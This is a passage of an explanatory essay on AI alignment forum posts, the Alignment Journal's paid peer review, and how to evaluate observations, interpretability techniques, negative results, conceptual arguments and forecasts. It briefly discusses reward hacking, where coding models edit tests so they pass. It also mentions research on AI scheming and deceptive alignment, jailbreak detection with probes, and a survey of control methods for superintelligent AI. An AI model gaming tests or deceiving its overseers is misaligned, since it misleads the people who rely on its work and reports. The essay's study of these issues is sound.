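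Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the academic side, but they credit the newer community with popularising the whole field. They also describe some of its work as a real advance, such as the research on "induction heads". Academics had studied individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The induction heads research went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

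Some ideas also travelled from the forums into academic papers. In 2020 nostalgebraist published the logit lens on LessWrong. A language model processes text in layers, and the logit lens shows what word the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as widely used, and Chuang and colleagues built on a similar idea in a method for making models more factual, presented at ICLR in 2024. Other researchers have since criticised the logit lens as a very incomplete explanation of what causes a model's output. The paper on Goodhart's law that began as Garrabrant's forum post is still cited, for example in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). These remembered successes do not show how many good forum ideas academics never noticed.

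The two groups have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, including both Casper and Nanda, and appeared in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. An interpretability post from 2026 is therefore less likely than one from 2021 to come from someone unfamiliar with the academic field.

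### Social ties and forum argument

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge and sustains itself. They analysed its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student finds the forums while looking for like-minded people, takes a job at an AI company because of what the community discusses, and keeps reading research on the forums in the evenings.

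On this account, the people judging a post may have learned what good research looks like from the same forum as its author. They would then understand the post quickly but be slow to notice assumptions they share with the author. This interpretation of how a community works can't establish that a particular post is wrong or unoriginal, and university departments also train their own critics. When someone shared the paper's opening on LessWrong, it received three comments. One reader found it hard to read and couldn't identify the main point, the person who shared it explained that it was not their paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

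Other evidence about the readership fits this account only loosely. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong discusses AI risk, reports that 56.5 per cent of the forum's members work in computing. Those members should be better at spotting a repeated computing result than a repeated argument from economics or philosophy.

An alignment researcher who publishes mainly on arXiv complained that theoretical alignment posts on the forum are repetitive. The researcher thought the forum rewards attacking someone else's framework more than developing a useful new one, and said that after reading about 20 of these attacks, they could predict how the next would go.

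Transformer reports a related worry about research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. A group of critics compared this research with studies from about 50 years ago that claimed apes had learned language. They noted that a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers on scheming, and feared that its members would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stricter evidence for it. Transformer's main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, which makes the article's criticism of the field somewhat more notable. The article also credits the two forums with quick, detailed and good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues.

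### Checking whether a post is new

A search that uses only the post's own vocabulary will mostly find other forum posts. It is better to describe the idea in plain words and then look for the name that another field gives it. Casper and his commenters suggested several pairs of terms that could save a reader some time:

| Term in alignment writing | Academic term to search for | Shared subject |
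|---|---|---|
| Superposition, polysemanticity | Entanglement, distributed coding | Several concepts stored in the same neurons |
| Causal scrubbing | Causal abstraction | Testing whether a simple explanation matches what a network does |
| Contrast-consistent search | Contrastive probing | Finding signs of truth or falsehood in a model's internal activity |
| Deceptive alignment | Trojans | Harmful behaviour that stays hidden until certain conditions arise |
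| Finite factored sets | Causal representation learning | Studying causes without variables chosen in advance |

The academic term in each row is a place to start reading, but it does not always mean the same thing as the forum term. For example, one reader called it a big stretch to treat deception as a kind of trojan, because a trojan makes a system behave very differently when a particular cue appears, and deception does not have to work that way.

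A recent survey article is usually the quickest way into an unfamiliar literature. A reader can follow its references back to the earliest similar work, then look up who has cited that work since. The post's comments are also worth searching. One commenter pointed out that causal scrubbing resembled several years of papers on causal abstraction, while admitting that they had not looked at the match closely.

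AI systems can now do much of the searching for earlier work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four AI agents surveyed earlier methods before five others began work on a problem, and each of the five did its own web search before choosing what to try. A reader can ask a model for the closest earlier work in three or four named fields, then open the papers to confirm that they exist and that the model described them accurately. Judging whether a small difference from an earlier paper matters is harder to delegate, as the complaints about AAAI's AI reviews suggest.

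A post usually gives some indication of how well its author knows the field. Good signs include naming the closest earlier result and explaining exactly what the author has added, using the academic name for an idea, comparing a new method with the best existing one, and citing critics from outside the community. A long list of references is weaker evidence, particularly if most of them are other forum posts or the text never discusses them. If an author writes only that they have not seen the idea before, readers need to know where they looked.

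## The Alignment Journal and paid review

An author with a new theorem about alignment has had no well-suited place to publish it, because forum readers may never check the proof and conference reviewers may not see why the theorem matters. The Alignment Journal, which is peer-reviewed and opened to all authors on 22 October 2026, is meant for this kind of work. It pays its reviewers, and one reviewer of each accepted paper writes a short public assessment of it.

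*An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* (2026) gives priority to work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a well-known benchmark. *An Alignment Journal*, published by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues in April 2026, sets out the plans in more detail. It accepts that a few forum papers attract deep scrutiny, but argues that expert review there often reaches only the most popular work. The founders chose a journal over a conference because a journal can take papers all year, needs no event, and can more easily use reviewers from neighbouring fields.

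### Five years of doubts

The idea is older than the Journal. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a 2021 forum post, argued that papers such as *Logical Induction* were hard to get accepted at existing venues, and that conference referees rarely considered a paper's importance for alignment. It proposed that reviewers sign their reports and that the journal publish them, since anonymity seemed impossible in such a small field.

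Most replies were discouraging. One critic argued that a journal helps authors only if it has prestige, which a new one would lack, and that the big AI conferences were quickly becoming more welcoming. Another participant had heard safety researchers dismiss papers just for appearing in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. A third feared that alignment would become more isolated from mainstream AI research. The author settled for the smaller idea of reviewing posts on the Alignment Forum, which Shimi, Collman and Perret tried that year.

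The first critic did say what would change their mind. They would support a journal once most of these things were true:

- Alignment researchers published three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers on causal inference did in 2021.
- About six suitable tenured professors wanted to edit it.
- More than 20 great papers a year could not get into other leading AI journals. The critic put the number in 2021 at about two.
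- There was more than a 20 per cent chance that someone else would start a worse journal within three years.

The Journal no longer seems to have trouble finding professors. Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and one of its advisers, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026. The case for the Journal depends more on how many great papers have nowhere to be published, which is harder to establish.

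The founders also had some practice from ILIAD, a 2024 conference on the mathematics of alignment that produced a first volume of nine papers. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), producing it took more than eight months, which the organisers called silly. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, they decided to pay reviewers.

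### From preprint to published paper

Authors must first post their paper on a recognised preprint server, such as arXiv or PhilPapers, under their own names. The Journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow, such as position papers, which arXiv now accepts only after peer review.

Editors then decide whether to send the paper for full review or reject it, which is called desk rejection. The Journal has been developing an AI report to help editors spot errors that they can confirm. If the reports prove accurate, software may eventually return a faulty paper before any editor sees it, and the authors could resubmit after considering the criticism. When a paper passes this stage, a senior editor usually recruits another editor to lead the review.

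The paper's title and abstract then appear on the Journal's home page, where any researcher can volunteer to review it. Editors judge volunteers by their expertise, like any other candidate. They also plan to use a language model to find suitable reviewers in other fields, and will normally invite at most one reviewer the authors suggested. Linda Linsefors, who found the error in *Circuits in Superposition*, is the sort of reader this system could attract. If no such reader volunteers, an editor has to find one.

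Publishing the list lets outsiders work out which papers the Journal reviewed but never published. Riedel and colleagues recognise that this may put some authors off, especially in fields where rejection is normally private. The responses they had received by April were mostly in favour.

Under the April plan, reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous to them, and the discussion is private. Reviewers can ask for clarification before writing a full report, which might have kept Shimi's team from criticising Kokotajlo for a claim he had not made. If the Journal provides an AI report, it would probably arrive only after the reviewers had posted their own, so that it did not steer them all towards the same points.

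If the editors accept the paper, the Journal names the reviewers unless there is an unusual reason to protect them. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, though the authors may publish the discussion if they think it was unfair. The founders admit that an anonymous reviewer could still get a good paper rejected without justification.

They chose privacy because they think people are less honest and more defensive when they argue in public, and because a long public exchange is a poor guide for later readers. But readers of an accepted paper cannot see which objections the reviewers raised or judge for themselves whether the authors answered them, as they could in a forum thread.

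The Journal is an archival venue, so authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. It will consider a substantially extended version of a conference paper, but adding omitted proofs is not enough. Authors therefore take a risk by publishing in a journal that has no reputation yet.

### What reviewers earn

The organisers of ODYSSEY offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They offered another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a paper's public assessment, called a reviewer abstract. On average, a paper had 2.5 reviews at $300 each, so reviewing it cost about $850, including the abstract.

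The trial showed that reviewers would work on these terms, but not whether the money improved their work. By April 2026 the organisers had not yet paid anyone or asked the participants what they thought of the scheme. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference came slowly. This might mean that the Journal should also pay for the later discussion, or equally that reviewers had been responding to the conference deadline.

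For the Journal, the founders proposed paying $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices. An excellent review would earn double, and each week saved from a four-week deadline would add $100. These are their two examples for a 20-page paper:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Quality bonus | None | $500 |
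| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | None | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

A reviewer of this paper would gain five times as much from writing an excellent review as from finishing a week sooner, so the scheme should not encourage rushing. The median evaluation at The Unjournal takes eight hours. If a standard review took that long, $600 would come to $75 an hour.

The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that they say a typical American research paper costs to produce. Two excellent reviews of the 20-page paper, both two weeks early and one with the abstract, would cost $2,700. A small journal with donors can afford this, but a large conference could hardly do the same. At $3,000 per paper, NeurIPS would have needed about $65 million for its 2025 submissions.

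These rates were a starting point, and the founders said they might change or abandon the payments if paying reviewers had bad effects. At launch, the Alignment Journal advertised paid reviewing, with a bonus for being early.

### A reviewer abstract for a theory paper

Abram Demski, whose forum post *Learning Normativity* Perret reviewed in 2021, published *Communication & Trust* in the ODYSSEY proceedings. The paper is about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever plan would have looked best before it received its evidence. Demski wanted to know when such an agent would see no reason to change how it makes decisions.

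Demski wrote in his own abstract that earlier proofs had relied on strong assumptions, and he offered a new approach in which an agent can communicate with itself at different moments. A reader unfamiliar with this literature would learn little from the abstract about what he had proved.

Daniel Alexander Herrmann, who wrote and signed the reviewer abstract, thought the more important contribution might be the definition of a "fair" decision problem, which Demski's abstract does not mention. Demski calls a problem fair if it penalises an agent only for the decisions its method leads to. If researchers agreed on a definition of fairness, they could compare decision theories without first assuming that one of them is right.

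Herrmann then explained the two main theorems. The first is that, in certain fair problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second gives conditions under which that expectation is self-fulfilling.

He also listed the paper's limits. The new theorems rely on strong assumptions too, and readers hoping for surprising mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". The framework assumes that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. It also treats those copies in a way that suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which makes it less useful for choosing between them. Herrmann recommended the paper to people interested in updateless decision theory or in how to evaluate decision theories generally.

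A reader could not have learned this much from a forum score or a bare acceptance. The organisers had asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a weakness precisely instead of calling something weak. Reviewers could draw on anyone's reports or replies, and the authors had to accept the result. The organisers had expected arguments over the wording at ODYSSEY, but there were very few. At the Journal, authors who cannot agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors can withdraw the paper.

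Reviewer abstracts can also help readers judge a paper's originality. An anonymous reviewer of another ODYSSEY paper, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, called its main result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. But none of the reviewers in the three examples that the founders published said how thoroughly they had checked the mathematics. NeurIPS at least requires reviewers to rate their confidence. It would help if reviewers added a sentence on which proofs they had worked through.

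### Which forum posts would qualify

The Journal accepts papers on three main criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs, methods and arguments must be sound, and authors must state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough by itself.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

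A paper does not have to be strictly new. The editors will accept a synthesis, or a translation of ideas from one field to another, if it meets all three criteria. Acceptance by the Journal therefore does not prove that a paper's authors had the idea first.

The editors also ask whether the main claim would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark in the paper. This rules out much of what researchers post on the forums. No editor has ruled on the examples below, but they show how the usual grounds for desk rejection might apply:

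| Ground for desk rejection | Forum post it might exclude |
|---|---|
| Findings about a model's internals, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish | Nanda's post on grokking |
| An agenda or position essay without a strong technical or conceptual contribution | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* |
| A test of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance | A report that a new model sometimes deceives its users |
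| A training technique judged mainly by its performance | A method that makes one model flatter its users less |
| A survey without deep synthesis | An annotated list of the year's papers |

Editors also usually turn away papers that only present a benchmark or dataset, and papers about attacking or defending models without engaging with theory. But they welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced systems, so an empirical post might qualify if its author used the results to test a more general claim.

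*Circuits in Superposition* would be a much better candidate, at least in its corrected form, because its result applies to a broad class of networks. The critique of natural abstractions by Chan, Lang and Jenner would be too. The Journal wants more counterexamples, refutations and impossibility theorems, and even failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain why they failed. But the founders said before the launch that they did not yet plan to publish experimental replications.

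Research agendas benefit least from the Journal. Like arXiv, it usually declines them, though it may accept one that contains a substantial argument or result, so a forum is still the obvious place to publish one.

### Conflicts of interest and other objections

The Journal's founders listed three risks of paying reviewers. In a small field, the editor who decides whether a review was excellent may be a friend of the reviewer, and that decision could be worth $500. Reviewers who receive less may suspect that the editor disliked their verdict. Other academics might also see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. The Journal has since arranged for members of its advisory board to hear complaints against editors.

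Payment could also weaken the sense of duty that leads people to review for free. The founders mention well-known research on incentives in blood donation and Israeli day-care centres, where money seems to have undermined people's sense of obligation.

Some of the best reviewers cannot accept payment, including foreign graduate students on education visas and most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories. The Journal intends to let reviewers send their fee to a charity, which the founders concede is a much weaker incentive.

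One reader of *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* asked what would happen if AI laboratories offered the Journal support in the hope of making their own kind of research more prestigious. A founder replied that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit, though the Journal might consider personal donations from laboratory employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors, funded the Journal's first year. The Journal is still connected to the laboratories through Tsimerman, who works at OpenAI, and the senior editor Benjamin Van Roy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind.

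Another reader thought that most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, and asked whether the Journal would consider speculative work on ideas that were not yet clear even to the author. A founder replied that the Journal could review a subject properly only if it had a good editor for it, and that a new technical journal had to be careful about fields with less objective standards. "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning," he or she wrote. The founder also said there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered most.

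By the time the Journal opened, the philosopher Seth Lazar was one of its senior editors, and it welcomed work connecting alignment with moral philosophy or decision theory. It asks for conceptual arguments that are precise enough to be wrong. This excludes the most exploratory philosophy, some of which, as the reader who raised the question had already conceded, probably could not be published in a journal.

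The founders warned that the project could fail by becoming a bottleneck in which researchers compete for status, making good alignment research even harder to find among the bad, or wasting people's time. It could also hinder other efforts if the founders coordinated badly with them. They promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community responded positively. Accepted papers would stay online even if the Journal closed.

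### The first submissions

By early September 2026 the Journal was inviting selected authors to submit. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit. On that date the Journal's home page listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers.

Three of the four papers are theoretical. One proves that a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if none of the reviewers is fully aligned, provided their interests together cover those of the person they serve. Another shows that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, and removes two assumptions from an earlier theorem. The third studies when an AI trained on an imperfect version of human values would cause a catastrophe. The fourth surveys ways of controlling superintelligent AI and concentrates on their weaknesses,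 so the editors do accept some surveys.

The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The survey had two of its three, one theoretical paper had one of its two, and the other two papers had none. This is weak evidence of how hard reviewers will be to find, because the Journal had only just opened to everyone. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though they expected to be slower at first. For now, the ODYSSEY proceedings are the best evidence of what this kind of review produces.

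### Public evaluations at The Unjournal

Researchers can also have their work reviewed by paid experts without submitting it to a journal. The Unjournal commissions and publishes evaluations of existing research, while the research stays wherever it is already hosted. A manager oversees each evaluation, and the evaluators receive a fee. David Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, also co-wrote several of the Alignment Journal's announcements.

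Readers of these evaluations can see the experts' full reasons, whereas the Alignment Journal publishes only a summary. The Unjournal has also tried accepting evaluations it did not commission. According to *Unjournal wants you to do an evaluation*, it offered $500 for the best one, to be awarded once it had eight good evaluations or at the start of 2025, whichever came later.

The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation* describes a focus on economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy-relevant research, including AI governance, which the Alignment Journal is unlikely to review at present. A forecast like *AI 2027* would therefore have a better chance of being reviewed at the Unjournal.

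In April 2026 The Unjournal's team was discussing whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal (*Team Discussion*, 2026). The team also discussed whether to evaluate *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a post by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord used partly redacted charts to estimate how much AI companies could still gain from more reinforcement learning, and concluded that they were near the effective limit. An evaluator could publicly check each step of that estimate without Ord having to turn the post into a paper first.

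## What different kinds of post can establish

A forum post may reach its readers before anyone competent has checked it, so they have to decide how much to take on trust. That depends mostly on how cheaply someone could check the claim without relying on the author. Anyone with the right training can follow the proof of a theorem. Other kinds of claim vary more:

| Kind of claim | Easier to check | Harder to check |
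|---|---|---|
| Observation about a model | Whether the same input produces the same behaviour | Why it happens |
| Measuring technique | Whether the code produces the output shown | Whether the output means what it appears to mean |
| Negative result | Whether the method lost on the task described | Whether it had a fair trial and would lose on other tasks |
| Conceptual argument | Whether the conclusion follows from the definitions | Whether real AI systems fit the definitions |
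| Forecast | Whether the events happened, once the date has passed | Whether the forecaster was skilful or lucky |

Other people examined the five posts below partly because they are all well known. An ordinary post that makes the same kind of claim will usually have been checked much less.

### An observation: glitch tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use the same list of 50,257 tokens. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that some of these tokens made OpenAI's models behave strangely. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 answered a similar request about another token with "You are a banana."

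They had found the tokens by accident. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, and while they were sorting these lists into groups of related words, the same few odd strings kept turning up near the centre of the whole collection.

To find more, they asked GPT-3 to repeat every token on the list and discarded the ones it repeated correctly. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in batches of 50, and it had trouble with 374. They classed about 241 of these as "merely confused" (ChatGPT turned "ysics" into "physics", for example) and the other 133 or so as "truly weird". They published a list of 141 candidates along with their prompts.

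A reader could test the main claim in a minute by pasting a token into ChatGPT. One commenter reproduced the wrong words and the sudden stops, but not the insults or the ominous remarks. Another tested a different OpenAI model with a script and found a token missing from the list.

Rumbelow and Watkins were less sure of the cause and offered a "possible, partial explanation". OpenAI had compiled the list of tokens from text scraped from the web but trained the models on a more carefully chosen collection. Some tokens might therefore be on the list even though they hardly ever appeared in the training data.

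Commenters traced several of the strings to the usernames of people on a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The username of someone who had posted tens of thousands of numbers could have become a token, and OpenAI could then have filtered out those comments as worthless for training. Another commenter warned that the tokens' position near the centre might be a side effect of how GPT-2 in particular was trained.

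The systematic check came in May 2024, when *Fishing for Magikarp* presented a method for detecting such tokens automatically and applied it to many models. Typically, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary was under-trained. The forum post's 141 candidates make up 0.28 per cent of the vocabulary they came from, which is within that range. The paper also describes glitch tokens as ones that are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appear in its training, which matches the explanation Rumbelow and Watkins had suggested.

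The observation held up, and the tentative explanation became the accepted one. But by 14 February 2023 the original demonstration no longer worked on ChatGPT, apparently because OpenAI had fixed the behavior. People can repeat an observation about a company's model only until the company changes the model, so an observation about a model with public weights is more useful to later readers.

The post also presented a method for generating prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. A commenter said a 2019 academic paper had done the same thing. The two halves of the post should therefore be judged differently on originality.

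### A measuring technique: the logit lens

A reader of nostalgebraist's logit lens post has to ask both whether the author saw what the post describes and whether the technique works.

The largest GPT-2 model represents each position in a text as a list of 1,600 numbers. It changes this list a little in each of 48 layers, then multiplies the result by a large matrix to get a score for every token that might come next. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist introduced the technique of applying this final step to the lists from earlier layers. The results often made sense. For example, when the model had to continue "an aut" in a passage about GPT-3, its middle layers produced "oreceptor", and later ones switched to the correct "oregressive".

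The post came with a notebook of code that anyone could run in a browser, and it stated that the lens shows only some of what is going on. Two commenters helped correct the analysis. nostalgebraist had described the input as vanishing in one sudden jump after the first layer, based on KL divergence, which does not behave like a distance. The plots the commenters suggested showed a smaller jump, and that the model preserved some input words much better than others.

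The notebook could not show whether the readings were right. The logit lens assumes that early layers store information in the same form as the last layer, but they may not. Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of two words, and its last layer represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). An earlier layer might store "cat" as (0, 1), and a later layer might swap the numbers back. The model would still output "cat", but the lens would read "dog" at the earlier layer.

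nostalgebraist had raised this possibility in the original post and given reasons why GPT-2 might avoid it. For one thing, each layer adds a change to the list it receives instead of replacing it, so there is little pressure to switch to a different form. By May 2021 nostalgebraist had tried the lens on more models and found that a modified version helped a great deal with some of them.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed how much the problem mattered. The logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. With one version of GPT-Neo, the readings made no sense until layer 21. The paper's solution, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer and *U* is the model's final matrix, the two methods calculate their scores as follows, leaving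 out a rescaling step:

- logit lens: *Uh*
- tuned lens: *U*(*Ah* + *b*)

The researchers choose *A* and *b* for each layer so that the resulting prediction is as close as possible to the model's final one.

Training pushes the tuned lens towards a model's final answer, so it may skip the model's intermediate steps. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might first work out "Texas" and then "Austin", but the tuned lens may show "Austin" at a layer where the model has only got as far as "Texas". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

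Researchers still use the logit lens, but they know more about when to distrust it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats its failure on early layers as well established. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It replaces the learned translation with a matrix *J* that estimates the average effect of a small change at one layer on the last layer. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves its input unchanged.

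From the 2020 post alone, a careful reader could conclude that the lens gave sensible-looking readings on GPT-2. It took about three years and work on several other models to find out where those readings were misleading. Any new technique that its author has shown on only one model may have similar problems, however good the pictures look.

### A negative result: sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted results they did not consider a good fit for a paper. They had been testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers hoped would make language models understandable. An SAE is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a request for help with a crime.

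The team wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting users with harmful intentions. Some users disguise harmful requests with "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The researchers trained detectors on prompts with some jailbreaks and tested them on prompts with new ones.

The researchers compared detectors built on SAE features with ordinary linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's raw internal activity. They had expected good SAEs to have an advantage because a linear probe might learn a quirk of the training prompts and fail when the quirk disappeared. A detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

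Contrary to expectation, the linear probes were nearly perfect and the SAE detectors did worse. The team concluded that linear probes needed little compute and worked very well, and it made basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

Readers had some reason to believe this result before anyone replicated it, because the team had hoped for the opposite. But a method can also lose a comparison because the testers used a poor version of it or chose an unsuitable task. The result shows that these SAEs lost on this task, and any conclusion about SAEs in general requires other tests.

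In a later test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. The test was not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. The paper had also started as a forum post. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reported that its results had become "substantially more negative" between the post and the paper. Someone who had read only the first post would have been too optimistic about SAEs.

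*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) suggests one reason for the disappointments. The researchers created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones an SAE should find. Three of the four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well using mostly the wrong features. SAEs might still be useful for other tasks, as Kantamneni and colleagues explicitly acknowledged.

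Results like DeepMind's suit a forum. A referee may see little originality in a method that failed on one task, and writing the work up for a conference would take time that the team would rather spend on something new. But other researchers were deciding whether to spend months on SAEs, and an early, informal warning was more useful to them than a polished one a year later. The post could also report the team's change of priorities, which is useful to know but not really a scientific finding.

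The comments also helped with interpretation. One researcher pointed out that when a simple method does well, the task was easier than it had seemed, so earlier successes with SAEs on such tasks were less impressive. The researcher added that such a result also means tasks on which interpretability methods beat simple ones are rarer than people had thought, which is a concern for the whole field.

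### A conceptual argument: reward and goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questioned the reward-seeking assumption behind his power-seeking theorems. The post contains no experiment. A reader can check its reasoning in an afternoon, but doing so only partly settles whether the assumption holds.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer that developers reward for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that during training, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so an agent rewarded each time it eats pizza might come to want pizza rather than reward.

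Turner was answering people who, as he later described it, seemed to think that reinforcement learning produced reward-seekers by definition. He named Yudkowsky as an example. The argument works well against that view, because "we trained it with reward" and "it wants reward" are different statements, and a reader can see this without trusting Turner.

But Turner also claimed that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. This is a prediction about real systems, so careful reading cannot confirm it. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the post to certain common training methods, in which the system adjusts its behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. A system that plans ahead by searching for the action that will bring the most reward might be different.

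In the written reviews, one reviewer ranked the post among the best of the year and referred to it often, though they had wondered while rereading it why Turner did not simply state the idea. Turner, in his own review, called it his most important post of 2022 and regretted its insider vocabulary. Another reviewer assessed its technical correctness, accepted a correction from other users, and then wrote that reward is sometimes the optimization target after all. In the comments, a researcher who sympathised with the idea thought that Turner had put it much too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than he believed.

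People still disagree about what evidence would settle whether language models optimise for reward. The models sometimes exploit loopholes in their training, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. Researchers call this reward hacking. One critic took it as proof that they do optimise for reward, and another user asked whether any theorem or paper supported that conclusion. Turner has since explained that by "reward" he meant the reward signal itself, and a model can exploit a loophole without optimising for that signal.

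Suppose a coding model has learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. It may want reward and know that passing tests brings it. Or training may have strengthened a habit of editing tests, in which case the model wants nothing beyond the passing tests. Both would look the same in training. To tell them apart, a researcher could put the model in a situation where it understands that editing the tests no longer earns reward and something unfamiliar does. Switching at once would count against Turner's view, while continuing to edit the tests would support it. Even then, the result might not hold for a model trained differently.

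A reader can therefore rely on the post for the distinction between being trained by reward and wanting reward. The prediction is still disputed, and a high rank in the Review does not help settle it.

### A forecast: What 2026 looks like

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022 as he expected it to happen, then wrote 2023 as if that history were true, and continued year by year to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, and challenged anyone who criticised it in hindsight to produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that had done better.

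A moderator curated the post, explaining that it would be valuable even if most of its predictions turned out false, because it was specific enough to argue with. Nobody could have endorsed it more strongly in 2021, because the predicted events had not happened and the post contained few calculations that a reader could check.

Jonny Spicer went back to it in 2025. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), he picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked each as right (2 points), ambiguous or a near miss (1 point), or wrong (0 points):

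| Spicer's verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | **19** |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 1 | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | **7** |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | **35** |

Just over half of Kokotajlo's predictions were right, but the share fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024. Spicer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. He multiplied this by a correctness score, which was 2 for a correct prediction, to get what he called a smartness score out of 10. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had averaged 2.50 in an earlier study that used the same system, but Spicer thought the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

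The scoring also needs checking. Spicer's table gives totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong predictions, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. A commenter noticed this but concluded that there must be 37 predictions, when 35 is correct. Spicer also reports an average of 1.43 points for correctness, while the numbers in the table give (19 × 2 + 9) / 35, or 1.34. He had changed some scores after a colleague's comments, which might explain the difference. None of these discrepancies alters the general picture.

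Spicer spent about an hour scoring Kokotajlo's predictions and relied mostly on intuition. He had to decide which sentences counted as predictions, and some were as vague as "The hype is building". When he had a language model repeat the scoring, it found two predictions he had missed. Another reader found better evidence for one of Kokotajlo's best predictions, an estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. Kokotajlo had predicted 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which in June 2024 was exactly the central estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures.

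It is harder to say how much skill this took. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether things he thought 80 per cent likely happened 80 per cent of the time. A reader in 2025 wondered whether a small, well-informed group would have found the story fairly ordinary in 2021. There is also a selection effect, because people reread forecasts that came true and forget the others.

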